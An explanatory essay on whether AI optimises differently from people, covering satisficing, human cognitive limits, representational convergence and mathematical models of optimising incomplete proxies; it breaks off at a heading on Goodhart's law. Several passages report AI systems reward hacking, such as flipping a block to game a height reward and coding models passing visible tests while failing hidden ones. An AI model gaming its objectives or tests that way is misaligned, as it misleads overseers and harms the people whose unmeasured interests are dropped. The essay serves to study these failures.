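# Whether AI optimises differently from people, and what the difference means in practice

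## What optimising is, and how two optimisers can differ

Optimisation is the search through a set of options for the one that scores best on some measure. A delivery firm optimises when it looks for the shortest route round forty addresses. Much of artificial intelligence (AI) works in a similar way. Developers pick a numerical measure, and a computer adjusts a system, or compares candidate answers, to raise the score. Such systems now beat the best people at chess, Go and poker, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from AI research, describes wins that came from strategies experts had never used. These systems may optimise differently from people, or they may do the same thing with more computation. To tell which, one has to look at each part of optimisation separately.

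An optimiser's objective is the measure it tries to raise, and its strategy space is the set of all options it could choose. *Defining optimization*, a page on open problems in agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), says that no formal definition of optimisation is generally accepted. *Selection vs Control* quotes and criticises a narrow definition, which counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally through possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but is not an optimiser under this definition, because its designers did the searching. *Selection vs Control* objects that the definition leaves out control processes, such as thermostats. *The ground of optimization* uses a broader definition that includes both a computer program solving a problem and a team of people building a house.

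The narrow sense is enough for comparing a planner with a program. Training an AI system is a search over possible settings of its internal numbers, but the finished system, like the bottle cap, may work without comparing any options. In that case, the optimising happened earlier, during training.

### The parts of a choice

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), broke a choice into components. The chooser has a set of options, *A*, and usually considers only some of them. Each option *a* can lead to one or more outcomes *s*, and a pay-off function *V(s)*, or objective, gives each outcome a value. The chooser also has some information about which outcomes follow from which option, at best a probability for each. An optimiser also needs a way of searching, a rule for handling uncertainty and a rule for when to stop. Two optimisers can differ in any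 of these ways.

Two optimisers can differ in whether they keep to the options they are given. Simon gave students and friends a business problem with a fixed list of choices, one of which promised either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the list and tried to invent safer choices. An ordinary optimisation program would pick one of the listed choices.

Objectives can differ even between people who think they agree. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled studying Milwaukee's playgrounds in the 1930s. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly, and the two managers appeared to share the same aims but quarrelled constantly over money. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city and put maintenance first, while the other saw it as a place where children played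 with adult guidance and put supervisors first. Neither could measure what a dollar spent on maintenance or supervision bought, so each fell back on a more immediate goal that he could judge.

An optimiser can use what it knows to narrow its search. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each side, allow roughly 10^24 legal sequences. On two such positions, Simon tried looking for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, checking the opponent's replies, and dropping the move if a reply spoiled it. This left fewer than 100 lines to examine. A machine that examines millions of lines has the same objective, but it will find moves that Simon's procedure never reaches. A search's optimisation pressure is how hard it pushes its objective up, for instance by comparing more options.

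Two optimisers who agree about everything else can choose differently because they treat risk differently. Suppose one road to the airport always takes 50 minutes, and another takes 30 minutes on nine days in ten and 120 on the tenth. The second road averages 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 120 = 39 minutes, so a driver who minimises expected time takes it, while a driver who judges each road by its worst day takes the first. Simon set out both rules as standard models of rational choice, but people often follow neither exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry cites a meta-analysis in which people weighed losses on average about twice as heavily as equal gains (mean ratio 1.97, median 1.69), though it also reports experiments, some with small stakes, where people's choices did not show this effect.

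The last difference is the stopping rule. A full optimiser stops when nothing better remains. Simon proposed that people usually take the first option that reaches their aspiration level, which is their idea of what would be good enough. He called this satisficing. His example was a house seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable and takes the first offer above it. The aspiration level rises if good offers come easily and falls if they don't. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) reviewed more than sixty years of later research and kept the core idea of searching for an option that meets an aspiration level without optimising.

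In principle, the house seller could do better by calculating the best acceptance price for each day. Simon showed that this equals the price the seller can expect on average from turning down today's offers and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. But the calculation requires almost complete knowledge of the probabilities of all future offers, which sellers do not have, so they start with a high acceptance price and adjust it as offers come in.

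In a 1976 essay, Simon pointed out that on the classical account of rationality, behaviour is determined by the actor's goals and environment. Two perfect optimisers with the same goals in the same situation would therefore choose the same option or equally good ones. Apart from such ties, if a person and a machine with the same goal choose differently in the same situation, at least one of them is not optimising perfectly, and the way each one searches is part of the explanation.

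People and machines can both satisfice and optimise. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common practice in machine learning for cases where engineers have several measures and no sound way to combine them. They optimise one, such as the accuracy of a classifier, and require only that the others, such as running time or the rate of false alarms, stay within set limits. People sometimes optimise by comparing every option on a short list.

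### Where an AI system's objective comes from

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and behaviour that earns a numerical reward becomes more likely. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot that earns reward for moving a mug towards the sink and loses reward for breaking it. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which a system plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and it does not need to copy human games. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. Developers usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks.

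The reward is nearly always a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want and captures only part of it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists current examples, including user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing automated tests as a proxy for working code. People have long used proxies too. Simon's lecture describes organisations replacing broad aims with measurable subgoals because nobody can act on the broad aims directly.

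Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the objective in a way its designers did not want. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a system whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward. The paper compares this to a student who copies another's homework to get the right answers.

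Researchers can show the gap between proxy and purpose by keeping two scores. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models small text-based tasks with a reward the models could see and a separate safety score hidden from them. The models earned high reward and did worse on the hidden score, without special training to do so. Further reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. The models settled early on strategies that earned high reward and did not discover the safer ones.

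### An invented bus timetable

In an invented example, a planner wants a short average wait for buses and has three timetables to choose from. Timetable A gives an average wait of 12 minutes and B gives 10. C gives 8, but it drops one village from the route. A person who would accept 10 minutes works down the list, rejects A and stops at B. A program that compares all three picks C. The program correctly minimised the average wait, which was its objective, but that average doesn't include the villagers who no longer have a bus.

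It took both the exhaustive search and the objective's omission of the requirement to serve every village to produce C. The planner can check this by changing one thing at a time. If the objective becomes the shortest average wait among timetables that serve every village, the same exhaustive search returns B, the timetable the person chose. If the original objective stays but the person's stopping rule replaces the exhaustive search, the program also returns B.

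The person is safe here partly by luck. If C had been first on the list, someone looking only at waiting times would have been satisfied with it and stopped before looking at B.

Suppose the list ends with a fourth timetable, D, which gives 9 minutes and serves every village. The person stops at B and never sees D. The full search with the fuller objective finds D, while the full search with the original objective still picks C. C saves two minutes over B. A wider search could have saved one of those minutes while still serving every village, and the other comes from leaving the village out.

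Simon said in his Nobel lecture that decision makers who cannot solve the real problem can look for a satisfactory answer in a realistic model of the world or for the best answer in a simplified one. C is the best answer in a simplified model that leaves out the village.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar laboratory case, in which a reinforcement learning system learned to steady the hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. It did so partly with magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The system's objective did not include strain. The researchers removed those coils from the system's options and retrained it with the same search method, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

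### Four kinds of unexpected answer

A machine's surprising answer can be an equally good alternative, a better one, a loophole or a mistake. The difference depends on what people wanted, which may not be what the objective measured.

| Kind | On the objective | On what people wanted | Bus example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal alternative | About as good as the human choice | About as good | Different routes, 10 minutes, every village served |
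| Better alternative | Usually better | Better | Timetable D |
| Loophole | Good | Bad | Timetable C |
| Mistake | Bad, whatever the system predicted | Bad | A timetable that promises 7 minutes because of a wrong traffic figure, and gives 13 |

A mistake, a loophole and an improvement can be hard to tell apart at first. A planner who sees only predicted waits of 7, 8 and 9 minutes can't tell that the first is a mistake, the second a loophole and the third an improvement. The strangeness of an answer doesn't show which it is either. When the Go program AlphaGo played its celebrated Move 37 in 2016, some players first suspected that the operator had made an error. Mario Krenn's search program for quantum optics experiments once returned a design that he thought impossible with the equipment he had allowed. According to Dharna and colleagues, he needed several days of discussion to see that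 the design was valid and used a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known.

Tests can only partly distinguish exploiting a loophole from making a mistake. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked AI-written programs against tests that the models could see and others that were held back. A program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones seems to exploit a loophole. But some of these programs were honest attempts that did not work on new cases, so the researchers had to read through the flagged programs themselves. In at least one case they judged that a model had hacked the task even though its program was correct. Mistakes can also make a model look safer than it is. Çağatan and Zhao found that behaviour which looked safe sometimes came from a misunderstanding of the task.

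The deeper difficulty is that the standard is often unwritten. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped block on a single spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish the two types of solution. That seems right if one can see only the system's behaviour, but the distinction is easier to draw once somebody says what the task was for. NIST, the US government's standards agency, takes a similar view in its 2025 discussion of AI models that cheat on tests. It says that whether a test measures what it should depends on the evaluator's intent, and that whether the model understood that intent is a separate matter. Likewise, if the village in the timetable example already has a good train and its residents would gladly give up the bus, C is the better alternative rather than a loophole, even though the program and its answer are unchanged.

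### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that AI optimises differently often treat three claims as one: that AI does better than people at some tasks, that it chooses differently, and that the difference matters.

Comparing how well two optimisers do requires scores on a common task, which exist for many tasks. Those scores show little about whether the optimisers reach different answers. A calculator is better than anyone at multiplication, but it gives the answer a careful person would have given. Simon remarked in 1955 that if a computer and a human being sat the same broad intelligence test, each would look like a genius on the parts where the other looked like a moron. Such a difference in strengths is still a difference in how well each does, and leaves open whether they reach different answers on problems both can handle.

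Showing that AI chooses differently from people requires giving both the same problem, with the same options and information, and comparing their choices. It also requires knowing how much people differ from one another. Two chess masters of equal strength may prefer different openings. If a machine differs from each of them no more than they differ from each other, its choices are not evidence that it optimises differently from people.

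Whether the difference matters depends on the results, judged by what people wanted. A different solution that is equally good may be interesting but change nothing for anybody. A system can also do harm without being better than people at anything. The planner's program only compared three numbers, which a child could have done, but its choice left a village without its bus.

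## The argument from human limits on time, computation and communication

Simon's account allows two optimisers with the same goal to search differently, but it doesn't explain why machines in particular should search unlike people. The Princeton cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths offered an explanation in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He uses a standard method in his field, which is to work out what problem a mind has to solve and then ask what a good solution would look like. He argues that the problems people face all come with three limits: people have at most a lifetime to learn, they have one brain of fixed capacity, and they cannot copy its contents into another. Many of the habits we think of as intelligence are good responses to these limits, so a system without the limits need not share the habits.

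### From limits to habits

Because people live for a limited time, they have limited data to learn from. A person who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not survive long enough to see them, and a whole life offers well under a million hours of experience. To learn from so little, people need good inductive biases, which are influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data, such as a child's expectation that a new word names a whole object. Griffiths suggests that some of these biases come from evolution. For a machine, the amount of data depends mostly on the budget. AlphaGo had many human lifetimes of practice, and the language model GPT-3 was trained on more than 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly what one person would say by talking without pause for 5,000 years.

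People break problems into parts because their computing capacity is fixed. They can't add processors to their brains when a problem is hard, as an engineer can with a computer. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) gives the usual estimates that short-term memory holds about seven chunks and that moving one into long-term memory takes around eight seconds. People therefore set subgoals that they can reach one at a time, and they reuse partial solutions from earlier problems.

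The third limit, on communication, accounts for teaching, language and culture. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be such a bad outcome for a robot that could pass everything it had learned to the next one. People have to pass on knowledge more slowly. A teacher picks out the most useful examples because the pupil has little time, and writing preserves a discovery after its author dies. A Go player can learn from centuries of other people's games only by studying records and commentary, whereas copies of a program can practise in parallel and pool the results directly.

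The limits also make each other worse. A slow brain could finish more of its calculations if it had more time, and it could use other brains' calculations if it were directly linked to them.

### The Rubik's cube

Griffiths's clearest case is the Rubik's cube. Mathematicians and programmers have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve it from any position, but the fastest people use about 50. Their method, which fits in a short booklet, is to memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred set sequences of turns and work through subgoals, such as completing one side first.

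The shortest solutions to a Rubik's Cube have little structure that anyone could explain in a booklet. Griffiths describes them as stored in a gigantic lookup table. This is a simplification, because the cube has about 43 quintillion positions and practical programs combine smaller tables with search, but his point still holds. Partway through a shortest solution, the cube may look as scrambled as at the start, with no finished side to show progress. A person could follow the 20 moves from a printed list, but could not work them out or remember such a list for every position.

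The machine's solution is better if only the number of turns matters, but a solver who must also learn and remember the method can't use it, so the 50-move method is better for them.

The same contrast appears in Go, where nobody knows perfect play. Experts usually understand a move by its goal, such as securing a corner or threatening a group of stones. Some experts have called the play of Go programs alien, and Griffiths thinks this is because they could not find the goal behind particular moves. A program may choose a move because it slightly raises the chance of winning many moves later, summed over a large number of possible continuations, which is a reason no commentator could put in a sentence.

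Griffiths adds that a player with enough computation could plan to the end of the game and would need no subgoals. No Go program has that much computation, so programs look some way ahead and then rely on a learned estimate of who is winning. This estimate partly replaces the subgoals that people use, but it is a single number and has no name that a human player would recognise.

### Bounded rationality and the cost of thinking

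Simon is known for the idea of bounded rationality, which is rational choice by someone with limited knowledge and limited capacity to calculate. One form of it is satisficing, or choosing an option that is good enough, but this leaves open how good that should be. Later researchers have tried to answer that question by taking into account the time and effort that thinking requires. In their approach, called rational metareasoning, they study which computations a reasoner should carry out before acting.

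On the classical account, a chooser picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[*u*(*x*)], where *x* is the outcome. In the version Griffiths sets out, the reasoner first picks a computation *c*, so as to maximise

max over *a* of E[*u*(*x*) | *a*, beliefs after *c*] − cost(*c*).

In words, it is how valuable the best action appears after thinking, minus a penalty for the thinking. A reasoner should stop when the penalty for another step would exceed the value that step is likely to add.

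Suppose a solved cube earns 100 points, minus 1 for each turn, so the 20-move solution scores 80 and the 50-move solution scores 50. Finding the solution also uses up points. For a person, it might use 1,000 for the short solution and 10 for the booklet method, so the booklet method is better, by 40 to −920. For a computer, it might use 2 for the short solution and 1 for the booklet method, so the short solution is better, by 78 to 49. The person and the computer have the same goal and follow the same rule, and neither has made a mistake. They choose differently because thinking takes them different amounts of effort.

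Griffiths uses this to explain why people seem error-prone to psychologists but remarkably efficient to computer scientists. Shortcuts that save effort produce both the errors and the efficiency. But finding the best computation also takes computation, and may be harder than solving the original problem, so the formula works better as a standard for judging human strategies than as a description of how people think.

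### The bitter lesson

Engineers have reached a similar view through their work on AI. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that make use of computation have been the most effective "by a large margin" over 70 years of AI research. The reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper. In computer chess, for example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on human knowledge of the game (Econlib, *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*).

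Sutton's criticism of other AI researchers closely fits Griffiths's argument. Sutton says they have worked as though the computation available to a system were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve it. People do face that limit, so a programmer who assumes it for a machine naturally turns to the solutions people use. Griffiths himself cites Sutton's essay on the point that getting more data is often easier than engineering good inductive biases.

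Sutton also urges researchers to build in only the methods for finding good approximations, and to leave out human ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetry. A system built this way starts without human concepts, but it may still arrive at them if they are good ones. The bitter lesson is about which methods perform best, and a method can outperform others by reaching familiar answers faster.

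### Human text and machine budgets

Griffiths concludes that machines need not share human habits, which is weaker than concluding that they won't. Limits on time, computation and communication give people a reason to use subgoals. A machine without those limits lacks that reason but may have other reasons to use them.

Language models have learned from an enormous record of people setting subgoals, teaching each other and settling for rough answers. A model can pick up these habits by imitation without ever having had the limits that made them sensible. How far this goes is uncertain. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, argues that training on internet text can produce competent behaviour but does not reproduce the constraints under which human thinking develops, and that this makes the failures of such systems hard for people to foresee. Both views could be right, since a model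 could reproduce the habits that people write down and miss the ones they don't. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience rather than from people.

Machines also have limits, since every calculation costs money and a car's software must decide before the car reaches the junction. *Less is More* (Cohen, Hinaut and colleagues, 2025) restates much of Griffiths's argument but goes too far in saying that modern AI faces virtually no restrictions on data, time, computing power or energy. Csaky expects that under a fixed budget, a system that adjusts its effort to the difficulty of each step will beat one on a fixed schedule. Adjusting effort in this way is metareasoning applied to machines. Griffiths also accepts that machines can be limited. His example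 of a machine with nearly all the human limits is a space probe, which has little power and a slow, low-bandwidth link to Earth, and must act on its own. He would expect such a machine to think more as people do.

The three limits also can't by themselves explain why people developed teaching and culture on the scale they did, because, as Griffiths notes, all vertebrates share them. Gazelles, for example, have short lives and fixed brains but never developed writing. A machine with the same limits might therefore cope with them in some other way.

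### The case for convergence

A more direct challenge is that capable systems may end up alike because they all model the same world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things outside, and in the hypothesis the shadows are data such as pictures and text.

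A network represents an input as a list of numbers. Lists from two networks are not directly comparable, so researchers compare which inputs each network represents as similar. If a language model places "apple" about as close to "orange" as a vision model places a picture of an apple to a picture of an orange, the two models agree on that pair. For each item in a collection of captioned pictures, the paper's main measure is the share of its ten nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks. A score of 1 means all ten are the same.

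Huh and colleagues found that language models which were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well across many tasks resembled one another, while weak models varied more. The paper gives three reasons to expect this:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room to differ.
- Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one.
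- Networks favour simple solutions, which rules out many elaborate alternatives.

There is also a mathematical argument for an idealised world. In it, certain learners come to measure the similarity of two events by their pointwise mutual information,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

the logarithm of how much more often the events occur together than they would by chance. If red and orange each appear in 10% of scenes, and both in 4%, chance would give 1%, and the PMI is log 4. A learner that sees pictures and one that reads descriptions would arrive at the same value, provided that each picture and each description corresponds to exactly one event. Colour gives some support. Similarities between colours learned from text, and others learned from pictures, both roughly match the way people see them.

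Real data don't meet the condition, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this. They also note that the best agreement they found between language and vision was only 0.16, and that designers often try to imitate human thinking, which could produce human-like systems even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

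### What the tests of 2026 found

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions among the pictures and measured how much higher the correct pairing scored than the shuffled ones. After the correction, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure of overall structure, but stayed at about 0.85 on a measure of near neighbours. They concluded that networks are coming to agree on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

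Models may agree only coarsely on which items are neighbours. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score for one pair of vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, a car's nearest neighbour is whatever other car is there, but in a large one the vision model finds a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The upward trend in agreement also did not continue among recent language models when the researchers ranked them by reasoning tests, though it partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

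In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that both results depend partly on the method of measurement. Correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend, and when the layer is fixed in advance, some of the trend in overall structure remains. Keeping ten neighbours while the collection grows also makes the test stricter, but that can't fully explain the fall, because pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. For now there is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories, but little evidence that they share fine detail. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that nobody can settle the full hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation.

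For optimisation, though, it matters more whether systems that represent a problem alike also solve it alike. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity of the models' representations was 0.875 in the layers before a sign of the right answer appeared and 0.274 in the layers after it. Pairs of models that gave different answers had, if anything, more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer. The absolute scores are weak evidence, since untrained networks scored higher on this measure than trained ones. The drop between the earlier and later layers is more informative, and suggests that models can represent a problem similarly at first and then process it differently.

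### What each side predicts

The two arguments conflict less than they appear to. Two cube programs with unlimited computation would both find shortest solutions, so they would agree except where several solutions tie for shortest, and both would differ from the human champion. As machines converge, they become more like people only if people are near the point the machines converge on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) draws out the prediction that, if brains share the common representation, whatever makes models more alike, such as scale and competence, should also bring them closer to recordings of brain activity.

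If Griffiths is right, machine choices should look strangest when a system has plenty of data and computation and has not learned from people, as in self-play. They should look more familiar when the system has learned from human text or must act quickly on little data. Penalising a program for each step of computation should lead it to use subgoals and reusable routines.

If Huh and colleagues are right, systems trained on many tasks should grow more alike as they improve, even without human examples. They don't predict this for a system with one narrow job, which may do better with a shortcut that has little to do with the rest of the world. A Go program has one narrow job, so its alien moves fit both accounts. It would be harder to reconcile the convergence view with a broadly capable system that was trained without human text and kept categorising the world in ways people could not follow.

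## Mathematical models of optimising an incomplete objective

The village in the timetable example lost its bus because the program searched every option and the objective left the village out. Machines with plenty of computation can search far more widely than people, so it matters whether a wider search always makes such an omission more harmful. Several groups of researchers have studied this with mathematical models. Their theorems describe how the results of optimising one objective change as the search becomes more thorough. The theorems apply to any optimiser, including a company or a government, so they can't show that AI optimises differently from people.

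*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives proving a precisely stated theorem as an example of a complete objective. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a high score is exactly what people want. Driving has no such checker, and although imitating human drivers is a natural proxy, a system may score higher on this proxy at the expense of what people want from a driver.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that most objectives resemble contracts. A contract between people rarely covers every situation, and people fill the gaps from law and custom. For example, movers know not to pack a customer's cat, even if the contract does not mention it. A program that optimises only its written objective cannot use law and custom to fill the gaps.

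### Four attributes and a limited budget

The best-known model is in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020). A person cares about *L* attributes of the world, so a state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers. Its true value to the person, *U*(*s*), increases with every attribute. Resources are scarce, so only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible, where *C* also increases with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives an agent a proxy objective that includes only *J* < *L* of the attributes. The agent then changes the world, moving only through feasible states, until the proxy is as high as possible.

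Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

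Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the site starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The agent raises the two attributes in the proxy equally, taking resources from the other two.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
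| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True value rises at first because low attributes take fewer units to improve. Raising one from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, while raising one from 7 to 8 would use 15. True value peaks at (5, 5, 5, 5), but the proxy keeps rising, so someone who watches only the proxy cannot tell that true value is falling. The end is the worst part, because between the last two rows the proxy gains 0.14 while diversity and well-being lose their last two points.

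A satisficer that accepts a proxy score of 10 stops at the best possible state, while one that requires 14 continues until the site's value has fallen back to its starting level. Stopping early helps here, but the designers would need to know where to stop, and they can't learn that from the proxy.

### The two theorems

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem covers any continuous proxy that increases with each attribute it includes and omits at least one. If full optimisation of such a proxy reaches a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. The proxy would then increase, so the state could not have been final.

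This need not be bad, since the omitted attributes may matter little. The second theorem gives the condition under which the damage has no limit. For every level of true value *u*, however low, the set of states that are feasible (ignoring the floors) and worth at least *u* must be compact. Here, that means the set includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity, so changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is infeasible or worth less than *u*.

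Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this condition holds if and only if, for every level *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute, there is some number *B* such that full optimisation takes true value down to *u* or lower whenever the omitted attribute's floor is below *B*. (If the state never settles, true value keeps returning to about that level or below.) The result doesn't depend on how the agent searches. The main reason to expect the condition to hold is diminishing returns, meaning that the more of an attribute there is, the less value another unit of resources adds.

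*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) shows why the floor matters with a smaller example that has two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. True value is *x* + *y*, the budget is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and the proxy is happiness alone. If neither attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends with happiness at 4.25 and beauty at 0. If beauty could fall to −10, the agent would lower it that far, because doing so frees enough resources to raise happiness to 4.32. True value would drop from 4.25 to about −5.7, for a gain of 0.07 on the proxy. Lowering the floor further could make the loss arbitrarily large.

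### Neth's objections

With the floor at zero, the same example is much less alarming. A world that starts at (3, 3) is worth 6 and falls to 4.25, but one that starts at (2, 2) is worth 4 and ends up worth slightly more. The second theorem therefore shows that optimising a proxy would be disastrous if some floor were low enough but, as Neth points out, not that any real floor is that low.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition excludes reasonable ways of valuing the world. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, because every feasible state is then worth at least that minimum, and the feasible states extend to infinity. The harm can still occur in such cases. For example, converting *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 does not change which states are better than others, and an agent that maximises happiness alone will still end in the same corner.

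Neth proposes two conditions instead. One, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in the best feasible states. When this holds, fully optimising the proxy never reaches a best state. The website meets the condition because its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5). Fully optimising the proxy results in a state worth 5.9 points less, a shortfall Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. If measuring and maximising true value would use up less than 5.9 points of value, the designers should do that instead.

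An outcome that falls short of the best state may still improve on the present, so Neth adds a stronger condition, Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute omitted from the objective is currently above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, fully optimising the objective leaves people worse off than they were.

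Actual Balance is stricter than it needs to be. With no diversity and the other three attributes at about 5.8, the website would be worth 17.3, which is more than its starting value of 16. The condition therefore fails, yet optimising the proxy still lowers the site's value to 14.1. It would be enough to compare the current state with the states in which all the omitted attributes are at their floors, since the first theorem shows that the final state is one of these.

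Neth's conditions make the case against proxies more modest and believable. They require only that the omitted attributes matter, not that the possible harm is unlimited. Like the original theorems, though, they describe the end of the process and don't indicate how soon the decline begins. They also apply fully to people. One of Neth's examples is a university department that maximises its number of publications and ends up flooding journals with versions of the same paper. Neth expects AI to make the problem worse because developers train it under heavy optimisation pressure and may deploy it widely. Researchers have measured a similar rise and fall in trained models.

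### Picking the best of many strategies

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent changes the world gradually. Many commercial systems instead pick one strategy from a long list. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2019) calculates how often such a system picks a bad one. Its example is a program that sets insurance prices. Some reasons for charging customers different prices are legitimate, but the program may also find it profitable to exploit customers' psychology or their reluctance to shop around.

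In this model, a strategy is unethical if customers, regulators or others might penalise the company on learning of it, for instance with fines or boycotts. The program's objective leaves out these penalties, so it picks the strategy with the highest apparent return, meaning the return before penalties. If ethical and unethical strategies are equally good after penalties, the apparent returns of the unethical ones will have a higher average and, if the penalties vary, a wider spread.

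Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical and *p* the probability that the program picks one. The paper's unethical odds ratio is

Υ = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)],

which compares the odds of a bad pick by the program with the odds of a bad pick at random. If 5% of strategies are unethical, the random odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. With a ratio of 10 the program's odds are 0.53, which is a probability of about 35%. Cutting the share of unethical strategies to 1% would still leave a probability of about 9%.

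A longer list of strategies can make an unethical pick more likely even if the share of unethical strategies stays the same. Suppose apparent returns are normally distributed and the average is half a standard deviation higher for unethical strategies. A return two standard deviations above the ethical average is then about 2.4 times as common among unethical strategies as among ethical ones, and a return four standard deviations above it is about 6.5 times as common. The best of a million strategies usually has a higher apparent return than the best of a hundred, so it is more likely to be unethical.

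The size of this effect depends on the tails of the distribution, which describe how common extreme returns are. If returns follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, any systematic advantage for unethical strategies makes the probability of picking one approach 100% as the list of strategies grows. With fat tails, even ethical strategies occasionally have enormous returns, so a small advantage determines which strategy is picked less often. The odds ratio then approaches (1 + γ)^ν, where γ is the extra spread of the unethical returns and ν is lower for fatter tails. If ν is 7, an extra spread of 5% gives a ratio of about 1.4 and one of 50% gives about 17, while a higher average return alone makes no difference in the limit.

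Beale and colleagues checked this with simulated lists of 10,000 strategies, of which 10% were unethical. The table gives the probability that the top strategy was unethical.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Thin tails (normal) | Fatter tails (Student *t*, ν = 12) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Average higher by 0.5 | 41.4% | 20.4% |
| Spread 20% wider | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

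The basic calculation assumes that the strategies' returns are independent. But real strategies fall into groups of similar ones, and a thousand price lists that differ by a penny do not give a thousand separate chances of an extreme return. Beale and colleagues accept this and suggest estimating an effective number of independent strategies, which may be far smaller than the total. With thin tails, using the smaller number would lower the odds ratio.

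The assumption that the program has no information about penalties matters more. Subtracting the right expected penalty from each strategy's value would remove the advantage completely. The assumption was natural for a pricing program in 2019, but a language model trained on human text can often recognise a misleading sales tactic. It would still need to give the penalty enough weight.

The model also assumes that the two kinds of strategy are equally profitable apart from the penalties. If cheating customers tended to reduce profits even without penalties, unethical strategies might have no apparent advantage. Because the definition of "unethical" depends on penalties, a harmful strategy that nobody would ever punish counts as ethical.

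### Strong, weak and benign versions of Goodhart's law

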